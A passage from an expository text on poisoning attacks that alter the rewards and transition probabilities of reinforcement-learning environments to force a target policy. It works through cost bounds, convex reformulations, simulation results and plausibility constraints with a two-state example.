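The pairs $x=0.9$, $\mu=0.833$ and $x=0.25$, $\mu=0.4$ both satisfy this equation. Their average, $x=0.575$, $\mu=0.617$, does not, because an agent that stays with probability 0.575 spends only 0.541 of its time in High. The problem as written is therefore non-convex even with two states.

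A non-convex problem can still be easy to solve. In the two-state example, a few lines of algebra give the best attack. In larger environments, however, non-convexity removes the usual guarantee that a solver's answer is the smallest change.

### How leaving the target's rows alone makes the problem convex

In a non-target-only attack, the attacker adds the constraint $\widehat{P}(s,\pi_\dagger(s),s')=P(s,\pi_\dagger(s),s')$. Rakhsha and colleagues use this constraint for attacks on learners because the attacker then changes nothing while the learner follows the target policy. The constraint also removes every product of unknowns from the problem.

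When the target policy's own rows are fixed, its score $\rho$, values $V$ and travel times $T$ don't change, and the attacker can compute them by solving linear equations. Here $\rho$ and $V$ are short for $\rho^{\pi_\dagger}$ and $V^{\pi_\dagger}$. Under discounting, $T(s',s)$ counts the steps from $s'$ to $s$ with weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2$ and so on, and $T(s,s)=0$.

By the neighbour identity, the target policy beats the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$ by at least $\epsilon$ if

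$$V(s)-\widehat{Q}(s,a)\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon}{\widehat{\mu}(s)},$$

where $\widehat{\mu}(s)$ is how often the neighbour visits $s$. The left-hand side is already linear in the unknown row, because the Bellman equation multiplies each unknown probability by a known value.

The right-hand side still contains an unknown visit frequency. Under average reward, one over this frequency is the average length of the neighbour's round trip from $s$. The earlier formula gives this length as a linear function of the unknown row.

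Discounting requires a little more work. On average, the first visit to $s$ is discounted by

$$\eta(s)=1-(1-\gamma)\sum_{s'}d_0(s')\,T(s',s).$$

This number depends only on the starting states and the target policy's travel times, so it is known in advance. Each round trip then multiplies the discount by an average factor of

$$g=\gamma\sum_{s'}\widehat{P}(s,a,s')\left[1-(1-\gamma)\,T(s',s)\right].$$

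The discounted number of visits is $\eta(s)(1+g+g^2+\dots)=\eta(s)/(1-g)$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)$ gives the visit frequency, and turning the result upside down gives

$$\frac{1}{\widehat{\mu}(s)}=\frac{1+\gamma\sum_{s'}\widehat{P}(s,a,s')\,T(s',s)}{\eta(s)}.$$

The unknown row appears only in the numerator and only to the first power. Substituting this formula and the Bellman equation into the margin condition, and collecting the unknowns on one side, gives the final constraint:

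$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\widehat{P}(s,a,s')\left[V(s')+\frac{\epsilon}{\eta(s)}\,T(s',s)\right]\;\le\;V(s)+\rho-R(s,a)-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta(s)}$$

Under average reward, $\gamma$ and $\eta(s)$ are both 1, so it simplifies to

$$\sum_{s'}\widehat{P}(s,a,s')\left[V(s')+\epsilon\,T(s',s)\right]\;\le\;V(s)+\rho-R(s,a)-\epsilon.$$

The row $\widehat{P}(s,a,\cdot)$ is now the only unknown. The problem no longer includes the visit frequencies or the constraints that defined them.

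### One small problem for each row

Each of these constraints involves only one row, and making every row's change as small as possible minimises both the total and the maximum change. The attacker can therefore minimise the change to each row separately, whatever the value of $p$. This splits the problem into $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent problems, each with $|S|$ unknown probabilities. For the 100-state chain, the attacker solves 100 problems with 100 unknowns each instead of one problem with 30,100.

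In each small problem, the bracket in the constraint assigns a number to each possible next state, and the attacker has to lower the row's average of these numbers to a given level. To do this with the smallest change, the attacker takes probability from the next state with the highest number and gives it to the one with the lowest. Once the first state is down to the fraction $\delta$ of its original probability, the attacker moves on to the state with the next-highest number. The attacker stops as soon as the constraint holds.

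In the two-state example under average reward, with a margin of 0.1, the number for High is its value, 0.5. The number for Low is $-0.5+0.1\times2=-0.3$, because the agent needs two steps on average to get back to High. The right-hand side is $0.5+0.5-1-0.1=-0.1$. If "stay" keeps the agent in High with probability $p$, the constraint is

$$0.5p-0.3(1-p)\le-0.1,$$

which gives the same limit as before, $p\le0.25$. Cutting the probability from 0.9 to 0.25 moves 0.65 of probability from High to Low, so the row changes by 1.3 out of a possible 2.

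A smaller margin requires a smaller change to the transitions. Making "leave" as good as "stay", with no margin, takes a row change of 0.8, while a margin of 0.15 takes 1.66. Discounting slightly increases the required change. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an even chance of starting in either state, $T(\text{Low},\text{High})$ is 1.82 and $\eta(\text{High})$ is 0.909. The constraint then requires $p\le0.222$ for a margin of 0.1, a row change of 1.36.

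### Bounds on the cost

In the average-reward setting, Rakhsha and colleagues also give upper and lower bounds on the cost that do not require solving the optimisation problem. Both bounds use the gap $\chi_0$, the amount by which an action's original Q-value exceeds the state's value.

The upper bound comes from blending two rows. One is the original row. The other sends the agent to the lowest-value state with as much probability as $\delta$ allows. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the second row in the blend. With $\lambda=0$, the Q-value of the action is too high by $\chi_0(s,a)$. With $\lambda=1$, it is below the value of the state by at least $\beta_\delta(s,a)$, the left-hand side of the sufficient condition for a successful attack. The Q-value falls in a straight line between the two, and a loss of $\epsilon(1+D)$ per deviation is always enough, where $D$ is the target policy's longest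 expected travel time. The attacker can therefore choose

$$\lambda(s,a)=\frac{\chi_0(s,a)+\epsilon(1+D)}{\chi_0(s,a)+\beta_\delta(s,a)}$$

for every action that does not already lose by the margin, and $\lambda=0$ for the rest. Blending changes a row by at most $2\lambda$, so the cheapest attack costs at most $2\|\lambda\|_p$. The bound applies when the sufficient condition holds, which is what keeps $\lambda$ from exceeding 1.

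In the example, $\chi_0$ is 0.4, $D$ is 2 and $\beta_\delta$ is $0.5-\delta$. For a margin of 0.1, the upper bound is

$$2\times\frac{0.4+0.3}{0.9-\delta},$$

or about 1.56 when $\delta$ is small. The true cost of a non-target-only attack is 1.3. Part of the difference comes from assuming the lowest possible visit frequency, which leads the attacker to cut $p$ to 0.2 instead of 0.25 and raises the cost to 1.4. The rest comes from the estimate $2\lambda$, which ignores the fact that a tenth of the original row already leads to Low.

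The lower bound applies to every transition attack, including one that changes the target policy's own rows:

$$\|\widehat{P}-P\|_p\;\ge\;\frac{\delta\,\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\max\chi_0}{\max|V|}$$

A successful attack must shift Q-values relative to each other by at least the largest gap. A small change to a row shifts them only a little at first, but its effect can build up over later steps. How much it builds up depends on $\alpha$, the smallest overlap in probability between any two rows. If all rows lead to mostly the same states, the agent soon ends up in the same state whatever it did, and the effect fades. The factor $\delta$ appears because the attacker can reduce this overlap to $\delta\alpha$.

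This makes the lower bound very weak. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the bound is $0.24\delta$, or 0.000024 at the value of $\delta$ used in the simulations. But "leave" can be better than "stay" only if it leads to High more often, and the two probabilities start 0.4 apart, so at least one row must change by 0.4 or more. Rakhsha and colleagues improved the bound in 2021 by adding discounting, which limits how far the effect can build up even when $\delta$ is tiny. With $\gamma=0.9$, the new bound is at least 0.04 in the example, still only a tenth of the change any attack needs. An assessor can't use either bound to show that an attack would have to be conspicuous.

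### Searching when every row can change

An attacker who can also change the target policy's own rows often has cheaper options, but then the values and travel times change with the attack and the problem is non-convex again. Rakhsha and colleagues search for an approximate solution in three steps:

1. Generate a pool of altered environments by changing only the target policy's rows, in ways that raise its score.
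2. For each environment in the pool, recompute the values and travel times and solve the convex non-target-only problem from there.
3. Compare the results with the original environment and keep the cheapest.

The table shows the results of this method on the two-state example, again under average reward with a margin of 0.1. The pool consists of the original environment and four versions in which "leave" leads to High more often.

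| "Leave" leads to High with probability | Change to the "leave" row | "Stay" must lead to High with probability at most | Change to the "stay" row | Largest row change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (original) | 0 | 0.250 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.402 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.548 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.686 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.818 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

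If the search minimizes the largest row change, it keeps the version with 0.8, where that change is 0.60. A finer pool would allow a smaller change. The attacker can move about 0.26 of probability in each of High's two rows, so that "leave" leads to High with probability 0.76 and "stay" with probability 0.64. The largest row change is then about 0.53, well under half of what changing "stay" alone requires.

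The attacker can reduce the largest row change slightly further, to this example's minimum of 0.52, by also changing the row for Low. Cutting the chance of returning from Low to High to about 0.29 makes Low a worse state to end up in, which widens the difference between the two policies.

If attacks are measured by their total change to the transitions, a different attack is smallest. The attacker leaves "stay" alone and raises "leave" from 0.5 to about 0.964, for a total change of 0.93. This changes only the target policy's own row, the opposite of a non-target-only attack. It is possible only if $\delta$ is at most 0.071, because "leave" must keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of its original probability of leading to Low. So even with two states, the best attack depends on how the assessor measures the change.

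In simulations on the four-state chain, Rakhsha and colleagues likewise found that transition attacks could work with much smaller changes when the attacker was free to alter the target policy's rows. The sizes they report are the smallest that the search found, so the true minimum may be lower. An assessor who treats them as the minimum could overestimate how safe the environment is.

A search that finds no attack is just as inconclusive. Suppose the attacker in the example wanted a margin of 0.4 and the pool stopped at 0.8. Even if "stay" almost always led to Low, "leave" would win by only 0.38, so the search would fail for every environment in the pool. Raising "leave" to 0.9 allows a margin of nearly 0.5, so an attack exists for small $\delta$. A larger pool makes such failures less likely but takes longer to search.

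### How long the computation takes

The 2021 paper gives average run times on the chain environment for rewards alone, for transitions alone and for joint attacks, which change both:

| Attack | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 126.97 s |
| Joint | 8.35 s | 273.20 s |
| Joint, non-target-only | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |

The joint attack that may change any row is the slowest, partly because it first finds a reward attack and a transition attack separately. Restricting changes to non-target actions makes it about 200 times faster at 100 states. The restricted problem remains convex when rewards can also change, because an unknown reward enters the final constraint as a single linear term.

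The 2020 paper also timed attacks that changed only transitions, and only in the rows for non-target actions. With 100 states, these attacks took 1.17 seconds, compared with 157.25 seconds in the same tests when every row could change. With four states, the times were 0.03 and 3.30 seconds. The unrestricted attack took roughly 100 times as long in both cases, as expected, because its search solves the restricted problem again for every environment in its pool.

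Computing time would hardly deter an attacker in environments of this size, because even the slowest of these attacks takes less than five minutes. But the number of transition probabilities grows with the square of the number of states, so an environment with two actions and 10,000 states has 200 million of them. An attacker could split the problem by rows and share the work among many computers, but would still need to know and store the whole table. Rakhsha and colleagues list large and continuous environments as future work, and suggest grouping similar states together as one way to handle them.

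## Comparing the cost with changing rewards, and combining the two

An attacker with access to both the rewards and the transitions must choose which to change. In the two-state example, lowering the reward for "stay" by 0.52 gives "leave" a margin of 0.1. Moving 0.65 of the probability in the "stay" row from High to Low, a row change of 1.30, has the same effect. The sizes of these two changes can't be compared directly, because rewards have units and probabilities do not. If a warehouse counted its profits in cents instead of dollars, the same reward attack would measure 52 and the transition attack would still measure 1.30.

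In 2020, Rakhsha and colleagues measured attacks on rewards and attacks on transition dynamics separately, and suggested combining them in a weighted sum. Their 2021 paper does this by assigning a weight to each kind of change.

### A price for each kind of change

Let $C_r$ be the price of changing one reward by 1, and $C_p$ the price of a row change of 1. With $c(s,a)$ again standing for the change to a row, the cost of an attack is

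$$\mathrm{Cost}=\Big(\sum_{s,a}\Big[C_r\,\big|\widehat{R}(s,a)-R(s,a)\big|+C_p\,c(s,a)\Big]^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The attacker adds up the weighted changes to rewards and transitions for each state and action, then takes the same $\ell_p$-norm of these totals as before. If the weight on one kind of change is infinite, the attacker can only make the other kind.

The weights $C_r$ and $C_p$ can stand for anything that makes a change difficult, such as money or access. Rakhsha and colleagues mainly have detection in mind, since their attacker keeps the cost low to avoid being noticed. Only the ratio $C_r/C_p$ affects which attack has the lowest cost, because doubling both weights doubles the cost of every attack. The ratio depends on the unit of reward, so an assessor who switches from dollars to cents must also divide $C_r$ by 100.

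### The exchange rate between rewards and transitions

To make a non-target action unattractive, the attacker has to lower its Q-value. One unit of cost spent on rewards lowers both the reward and the Q-value by $1/C_r$.

Moving probability $m$ from one next state to another changes the row by $2m$ and so costs $2mC_p$. One unit of cost therefore moves $1/(2C_p)$ of probability. If the agent now arrives in $s''$ instead of $s'$, the Q-value falls by

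$$\frac{\gamma\,[V(s')-V(s'')]}{2C_p}.$$

By this measure, transitions are the cheaper lever when

$$\gamma\,C_r\,[V(s')-V(s'')]>2C_p.$$

The 2021 simulations use $C_r=3$ and $C_p=1$. Under average reward, this makes shifting probability more efficient than changing rewards only between states whose values differ by more than 2/3. High and Low differ by 1, so a unit of cost lowers the Q-value of "stay" by 0.5 when used on transitions and by 0.33 when used on rewards. The two would be equally efficient if $C_r/C_p$ were 2.

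Comparing the full costs also shows that changing transitions costs less than changing rewards at these values of $C_r$ and $C_p$. If the attacker changes only the reward and transitions for "stay", changing rewards alone costs $3\times0.52=1.56$ and changing transitions alone costs 1.30. The two costs are equal when $0.52\,C_r=1.30\,C_p$, or $C_r/C_p=2.5$. The simple rule therefore overstates how effective changing transitions is.

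The rule does not account for the margin. The agent takes two steps on average to return from Low, so preserving the margin requires a larger loss each time it chooses "stay". Moving 0.1 of probability to Low lowers the Q-value of "stay" by 0.1, but it also raises the loss the attacker must inflict by 0.02, so a reward cut of 0.08 would have the same effect.

The exact rule follows from the linear constraint for non-target-only attacks, which contains the travel times $T$ as well as the values. Transitions are cheaper when

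$$\gamma\,C_r\left(V(s')-V(s'')-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta(s)}\big[T(s'',s)-T(s',s)\big]\right)>2C_p.$$

In the example under average reward, the large bracket is $1-2\epsilon$, so the break-even ratio is $2/(1-2\epsilon)$. This is 2 when the margin $\epsilon$ is zero, 2.5 at 0.1 and 3.33 at 0.2. Discounting also favours changing rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, the break-even ratio at a margin of 0.1 rises from 2.5 to 2.78.

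At a margin of 0.2, the simple rule gives the wrong choice between changing transitions and changing rewards. The attacker cannot reach this margin by changing the "stay" row alone, even with $\delta$ close to zero. Redirecting "stay" entirely to Low and then lowering its reward by 0.1 would reach the margin at a cost of 2.10. Leaving the transitions unchanged and lowering the reward for "stay" by 0.64 costs only 1.92.

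### When it pays to combine them

In the example, an attacker restricted to "stay" has a reason to mix the two levers if the cheaper one runs out. Suppose the retention parameter $\delta$ is 0.5, so that "stay" must keep at least half of its original 0.9 chance of leading to High. Moving this chance down to 0.45 is not enough for a margin of 0.1, which requires 0.25. The attacker can make up the difference by lowering the reward for "stay" by 0.16. The joint attack costs

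$$1\times0.90+3\times0.16=1.38,$$

which is less than the 1.56 for rewards alone.

Rakhsha and colleagues use a similar construction to show how much a joint attack can cost at most. For each non-target action, they first work out a reduction in its Q-value that is certain to be enough:

$$K(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\;Q(s,a)-V(s)+\epsilon\,\frac{1+\gamma D}{1-(1-\gamma)D}\right\}$$

Here $D$ is the target policy's longest expected travel time, discounted when $\gamma$ is below 1. The attacker then takes three steps:

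1. Rank the possible next states from highest to lowest value, as $s_1,s_2,\dots$
2. Starting from the top, cut the probability of each state to the fraction $\delta$ of its original level and give what is left over to the lowest-value state. Continue while transitions are the cheaper lever by the simple rule and the total reduction does not exceed $K$.
3. Lower the reward to supply the rest of the reduction.

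If the attacker cuts the probabilities of the first $k$ states, the row changes by

$$G_k(s,a)=2(1-\delta)\sum_{j\le k}P(s,a,s_j)$$

and the Q-value falls by

$$F_k(s,a)=\gamma(1-\delta)\sum_{j\le k}P(s,a,s_j)\,[V(s_j)-V_{\min}].$$

The cheapest attack therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cost}\;\le\;\big\|\,C_p\,G_k+C_r\,(K-F_k)\,\big\|_p,$$

where $k$ can differ from one action to another. This is the upper bound in Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper. Unlike the corresponding bound for transitions alone, it needs no condition on the environment, because the reward cut can always supply whatever the transitions cannot.

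With $\delta=0.5$ in the example, $K$ is $0.4+0.1\times3=0.7$. Halving the chance that "stay" leads to High lowers the Q-value of "stay" by 0.45, and the construction cuts the reward by the remaining 0.25. The bound is $0.90+3\times0.25=1.65$. It exceeds 1.38 because the construction assumes the lowest possible visit frequency and so cuts the reward by 0.25 instead of 0.16.

The second step also cuts each next state's probability either as far as allowed or not at all, which can make the bound much too high. If $\delta$ is just below 0.222, cutting the probability of High as far as allowed would lower the Q-value by slightly more than 0.7. The construction then leaves the transitions unchanged and changes only the reward, so the bound jumps from 1.40 to 2.10. The real cost does not rise, since a smaller $\delta$ gives the attacker more freedom. For any $\delta$ up to 0.278, changing the transitions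 alone installs the target policy at a cost of 1.30.

### A lower bound on any attack

Theorem 1 also gives a cost that no attack can go below:

$$\mathrm{Cost}\;\ge\;\frac{1-\gamma+\gamma\,\delta\,\alpha}{2/C_r+\gamma\,\mathrm{sp}(V)/C_p}\;\max\chi_0$$

Suppose the attacker spends at most $c$ on any state and action. Then each reward changes by at most $c/C_r$, and each transition row by at most $c/C_p$. Raising one reward and lowering another can shift the difference between two Q-values by $2c/C_r$. Changing two rows can shift it by another $\gamma\,\mathrm{sp}(V)\,c/C_p$, where $\mathrm{sp}(V)$ is the value span. These two terms make up the denominator. The rest of the formula works as in the lower bound for transitions alone.

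For the example with $\delta=0.5$, the bound is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{2/3+1}\times0.4=0.072.$$

The proof overestimates the attacker by allowing the full amount $c$ for changing rewards and again for changing transitions. It also assumes the worst-case build-up of the effect over later steps, so this bound is also of little use to an assessor.

Bounds for attacks on rewards alone are much tighter. Under average reward and without prices, Rakhsha and colleagues show that the minimum cost of such an attack is between $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\max\chi_\epsilon$ and $\|\chi_\epsilon\|_p$. In the example, with cost measured by the largest reward change, these bounds are 0.156 and 0.52, and the true minimum is 0.26.

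### Changing the target's own rewards and transitions

The minimum of 0.26 is half of 0.52 because the attacker now also changes the rewards for the target policy's own actions. It lowers the reward for "stay" by 0.26 and raises the rewards for "leave" and for Low by the same amount. Raising the reward in Low favors "leave" because "leave" sends the agent there more often.

The table compares the lowest-cost attacks at $C_r=3$, $C_p=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, again for a margin of 0.1 under average reward. An attack's cost is that of its most heavily altered state-action pair ($p=\infty$).

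| What the attacker changes | Only "stay" | Every state and action |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| Transitions | impossible | 0.55 |
| Both | 1.38 | 0.51 |

Spreading the attack over the whole environment reduces its cost far more than combining reward and transition changes does. In the lowest-cost joint attack, "leave" leads to High with probability 0.75 and "stay" does so with probability of about 0.64. The attacker also lowers the reward in Low by about 0.17, whereas the reward attack raises it. Lowering it helps here because, with the new transitions, "stay" sends the agent to Low more often than "leave" does.

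The advantage of the joint attack depends on how the model combines costs. With $p=\infty$, once the change to the "stay" row costs 0.51, the attacker can make changes costing up to 0.51 at every other state and action without raising the total. Lowering the reward in Low therefore adds nothing to the total cost. Rakhsha and colleagues mention an alternative in which the cost is the sum of the largest reward change and the largest row change. The joint attack would then cost about 1.03, while changing only transitions would still cost 0.55. Rakhsha and colleagues describe the structure of the cost function as a modelling choice and leave other versions to future work.

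### What the simulations found

The 2021 paper tests attacks on planners in two small environments. In both, an action succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent lands in a random state.

- The chain has four states and two actions, left and right. The reward is 0.5 in $s_1$ and $s_2$ and −0.5 in $s_3$. The target policy is to go right everywhere.
- The navigation task has nine states and two actions per state. The reward is −2.5 in $s_1$ to $s_3$, 1 in $s_4$ and $s_5$, and 0 in $s_6$ to $s_8$.

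Rakhsha and colleagues vary the reward of the remaining state, $s_0$, from −5 to 5 while keeping the margin at 0.1. In a second test, they fix this reward at −2.5 and vary the margin from 0 to 1. They use $C_r=3$, $C_p=1$, $\delta=0.0001$ and $p=\infty$, and average the results over 10 runs. The plots are for $\gamma=0.99$, and they report very similar results for average reward.

In both environments, a larger margin raised the cost of an attack. Joint attacks could cost much less than attacks on rewards or transitions alone. They also cost much less when the attacker could change the target's own actions than when it could not, as in the two-state example. The joint attack never had the highest cost because its search starts from blends of the original environment with the best reward-only and transition-only attacks, so it can always use one of those attacks.

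For the chain with a margin of 0.1 and a reward of −2.5 in $s_0$, the paper gives exact figures:

| Criterion | Lower bound | Joint attack found | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.006 | 0.823 | 13.730 |
| $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.006 | 0.831 | 9.851 |

With these weights, the attack cost at any one state and action is at most 0.823, which is equivalent to changing the reward by 0.27 or moving 0.41 of the transition probability. The upper bounds are 12 to 17 times higher than the costs of the attacks found, partly because they come from a construction that never changes the rewards or transitions for the target policy's own actions.

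The lower bound of 0.006 reported for average reward looks like an error. Both actions in each state of the chain earn the same reward, so the gap $\chi_0$ is at most $\gamma$ times the value span, and the lower bound must be below $C_p(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta\alpha)$. For average reward, this limit is less than 0.0001. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is about 0.01, so the reported figure is possible in that case.

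The reward in $s_0$ affects the costs of the two attacks differently. If every reward and the margin were ten times larger, a reward attack would cost ten times as much, while a transition attack would cost the same. As the reward in $s_0$ moves far from the others, it dominates the differences between policies, so the cost of changing only rewards should grow roughly in proportion. An attack on transitions alone cannot cost more than 2 under these cost settings. The cost scales in the plots run to 9 for the chain and 15 for the navigation task, so any points above 2 belong to attacks that change rewards. At a margin of 0.1, the plots mark no failures of the transition-only attack for any reward in $s_0$.

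Both environments suit transition attacks because the two actions in each state earn the same reward, so the attacker never has to overcome another action's higher immediate reward.

### The reported limits on transition attacks

On the chain, the search found no transition-only attacks for margins above 0.85 under average reward or above 0.75 with $\gamma=0.99$. Under average reward, however, some attacks achieve much larger margins.

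For example, take the chain with a reward of −2.5 in $s_0$. The attacker could rewrite the transitions as follows:

- In $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the target's action leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.45, to $s_2$ with 0.449, to $s_3$ with 0.1 and to $s_0$ with 0.001.
- In $s_0$, the target's action keeps the agent there with probability 0.9. Otherwise it leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.045 each and to $s_3$ with 0.01.
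- Every other action leads to $s_0$.

An agent that follows the target policy spends only about 1 percent of its time in $s_0$ and scores about 0.37. The best neighbour policy differs from it only in $s_3$. An agent that follows this neighbour keeps returning to $s_0$, stays there for ten steps on average, and scores about −1.05. The target policy therefore scores about 1.4 higher, and leaving 0.0001 of each original probability in place hardly changes this gap.

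The attack replaces some rows almost completely, and its cost is nearly the maximum of 2, but it shows that 0.85 is not a limit of the environment. An assessor should read the reported thresholds as the points where one search method stopped finding attacks.

### Which results depend on the prices

Whether changing rewards or changing transitions costs less depends on the unit cost assigned to each. If both unit costs were 1, changing the reward for "stay" would cost 0.52 and changing its transitions 1.30, whereas at $C_r=3$ changing the transitions costs less. The simulations can't show that either method generally costs less, because their unit costs do not come from measurements of any real system.

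How much an attacker saves by changing both rewards and transitions also depends on the unit cost of each. Rakhsha and colleagues tried other combinations of unit costs and parameters and saw no qualitative change, but this cannot hold for every cost ratio. If changing rewards costs little enough relative to changing transitions, the best joint attack costs almost the same as changing rewards alone.

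The cost per unit of changing rewards or transitions does not affect whether an attack exists. It also does not affect how attacks that change only rewards rank by total cost, or how attacks that change only transitions do. Within either group, requiring a larger margin never lowers the total cost, and allowing the attacker to change more of the environment never raises it.

### When changing rewards does not work

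An attack on rewards is certain to have a solution only if the attacker can set each reward freely. In the example, if no reward may change by more than 0.15, no reward attack can make "leave" the better action. If the limit is 0.3, an attacker who changes only the reward for "stay" still fails, but one who changes all three rewards can succeed by changing each by just over 0.2.

In the linear MDPs that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study, the transition probabilities and Q-values are weighted sums of the same features as the rewards. This can prevent an action from ever having a clearly higher Q-value than the alternatives.

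For example, add a third action to High, called "flee", which leads back to High with probability 0.1. Suppose that the features of "leave" are halfway between those of "stay" and "flee", as its transition probabilities are. Its Q-value must then also be halfway between theirs. Any reward weights that make "stay" look worse than "leave" also make "flee" look better than "leave", so "leave" can never beat both. This is true however large the changes to the rewards are, so a larger budget would not help.

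Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment intrinsically robust if it passes their test. A successful attack on such an environment needs a total reward change that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. They also apply the test to an environment that Rangi and colleagues built in 2022 as an example of a target that reward poisoning cannot install. That environment has an ordinary table of rewards and two-step episodes. The best margin there is −0.1, so limits on the rewards can defeat the attacker even without shared features.

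The test covers only non-target-only attacks, which suit a learner. A planner differs because the attacker changes the environment only once. In the example with a limit of 0.3, an attacker who may also change the target's own rewards can succeed where a non-target-only attack fails.

Robustness also depends on how specific the attacker's goal is. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to attackers who would accept any of several actions in a state. In the three-action example, an attacker who would accept either "leave" or "flee" can aim for "flee", which is not halfway between the other two actions, so the right reward weights can make it the best action.

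Changing transitions instead of rewards would not help an attacker who wants the learner to choose "leave" if the learner estimates Q-values as weighted sums of the same features. Whatever transitions the learner observes, its estimate for "leave" will be halfway between its estimates for "stay" and "flee", so it can't exceed both. If the learner instead keeps a separate estimate for each action, the attacker could redirect "stay" to Low and make "leave" the best of the three.

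## Keeping the altered dynamics plausible

The costs in the last two sections measure how much probability an attacker moves, not whether the altered environment still behaves like a real warehouse or robot. A change with a low cost might require a well-stocked warehouse to go out of business overnight. The formal model places only two restrictions on what the attacker can write into a row, and both allow a wide range of changes.

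### What the constraints guarantee

Every altered row must remain a probability distribution, with nonnegative entries that sum to 1. A row that meets this condition is possible in some environment, but not necessarily in the one being poisoned.

The retention constraint requires $\widehat{P}(s,a,s')\ge\delta P(s,a,s')$. Any row that satisfies it has the form

$$\widehat{P}(s,a,\cdot)=\delta\,P(s,a,\cdot)+(1-\delta)\,G(s,a,\cdot),$$

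where $G$ is any distribution the attacker likes. In effect, the original environment picks the next state with probability $\delta$, and the attacker picks it the rest of the time.

As long as $\delta$ is above zero, every sequence of states that was possible before the attack is still possible. Rakhsha and colleagues use this to show that the poisoned MDP is ergodic. If the agent could always get back to a state before the attack, it still can, and new transitions only add more routes.

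But the constraint still lets the attacker add new transitions. If a transition's original probability is zero, the inequality becomes $\widehat{P}(s,a,s')\ge0$, which is always true, so the attacker can raise that probability to $1-\delta$.

For example, we can add a third state, Shut, to the two-state example to represent a closed warehouse. Low now leads to High with probability 0.5, to Low with probability 0.4 and to Shut with probability 0.1. Shut gives no reward, and the agent takes ten steps on average to get from there back to Low. Before the attack, neither action in High can lead to Shut, but with $\delta=0.0001$ the attacker can make "stay" lead from High to Shut with probability 0.9999.

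Minimising the size of the change encourages the attacker to introduce transitions that were impossible before. Under "leave" and average reward, High has value 2, Low 0.667 and Shut −2.667. The Q-value of "stay" is 2.533, so the attacker has to lower it by 0.533 to make the two actions equally good. This requires moving 0.4 of probability from High to Low, but only 0.114 from High to Shut. The smallest attack therefore uses the transition to Shut, which could not happen in the original warehouse.

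### Ruling out new transitions

The support of a row is the set of next states with positive probability. A support constraint rules out new transitions by requiring $\widehat{P}(s,a,s')=0$ wherever $P(s,a,s')=0$. The constraint is linear, so a non-target-only attack still splits into one small convex problem per row. The attacker must now use the worst next state that the action could already reach, instead of the worst state anywhere. In the three-state example, this raises the necessary row change from 0.23 to 0.80.

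In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible result, so a support constraint leaves the attacker nothing to change. If a move can only succeed or leave the agent where it was, the attacker can change the success rate but cannot send the agent anywhere else.

The simulations by Rakhsha and colleagues do not show how much their attacks depend on adding transitions that were impossible in the original environment. In both test environments, an action sends the agent to a random state with probability 0.1. Every transition therefore has an original probability of at least 0.025 in the four-state chain and 0.011 in the navigation task, so a support constraint would not have ruled out any of them.

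A support constraint is not enough to make an attack plausible, because it allows a transition that used to happen once in 40 tries to happen almost every time. An upper limit of the form $\widehat{P}\le\kappa P$ would prevent this and would rule out new transitions, since $\kappa\times0=0$. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018) describes models with upper and lower limits on each transition probability as a way to plan when the true probabilities are uncertain.

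In the original two-state example, "stay" leads to Low with probability 0.1, and "leave" becomes the better action only when that probability rises above 0.5. A limit of $\kappa=5$ therefore blocks every attack that changes only non-target actions. A margin of 0.1 requires a $\kappa$ of at least 7.5.

### Measuring the size of a change

An alternative to forbidding new transitions is to make them expensive. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence does this by comparing the ratios of probabilities instead of their differences:

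$$D(\widehat{P}\,\|\,P)=\sum_{s'}\widehat{P}(s,a,s')\,\log\frac{\widehat{P}(s,a,s')}{P(s,a,s')}$$

If the altered row includes a transition that was impossible before, the denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite. An attacker who keeps the divergence finite therefore also satisfies a support constraint.

The table compares the two ways of making "stay" and "leave" equally good in the three-state example.

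| Measure | Move 0.4 from High to Low | Move 0.114 from High to Shut |
|---|---|---|
| Largest row change | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Total change over all rows | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| KL divergence, $D(\widehat{P}\,\Vert\,P)$ | 0.51 | infinite |
| KL divergence the other way round, $D(P\,\Vert\,\widehat{P})$ | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Largest $\delta$ that allows the attack | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The impossible jump ranks as the larger change only under $D(\widehat{P}\,\|\,P)$. Swapping the two distributions reverses the ranking, because $D(P\,\|\,\widehat{P})$ is infinite when the attacker removes an old transition but can stay finite when the attacker adds a new one. The retention constraint works in the same direction as $D(P\,\|\,\widehat{P})$. It keeps $P/\widehat{P}$ at or below $1/\delta$, so $D(P\,\|\,\widehat{P})$ is at most $\log(1/\delta)$. A stricter $\delta$ rules out the move to Low well before the jump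 to Shut.

KL divergence also penalises an attacker for making rare events common. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 in a row with two next states gives a row change of 1.60 and a divergence of 1.76. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.9 increases the row change only slightly, to 1.80, but increases the divergence to 5.89.

Each attack in the table alters only one row, so the largest row change equals the total. Neither measure depends on how often the agent uses that row. Metelli and colleagues also use an average that weights each row by how often the agent visits that state and takes that action. They prove that, if the policy stays the same, the absolute changes in the discounted visit frequencies sum to at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times this average. With $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is 9. Since the absolute differences between two distributions can never sum to more than 2, the bound is uninformative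 once the average change exceeds 0.22.

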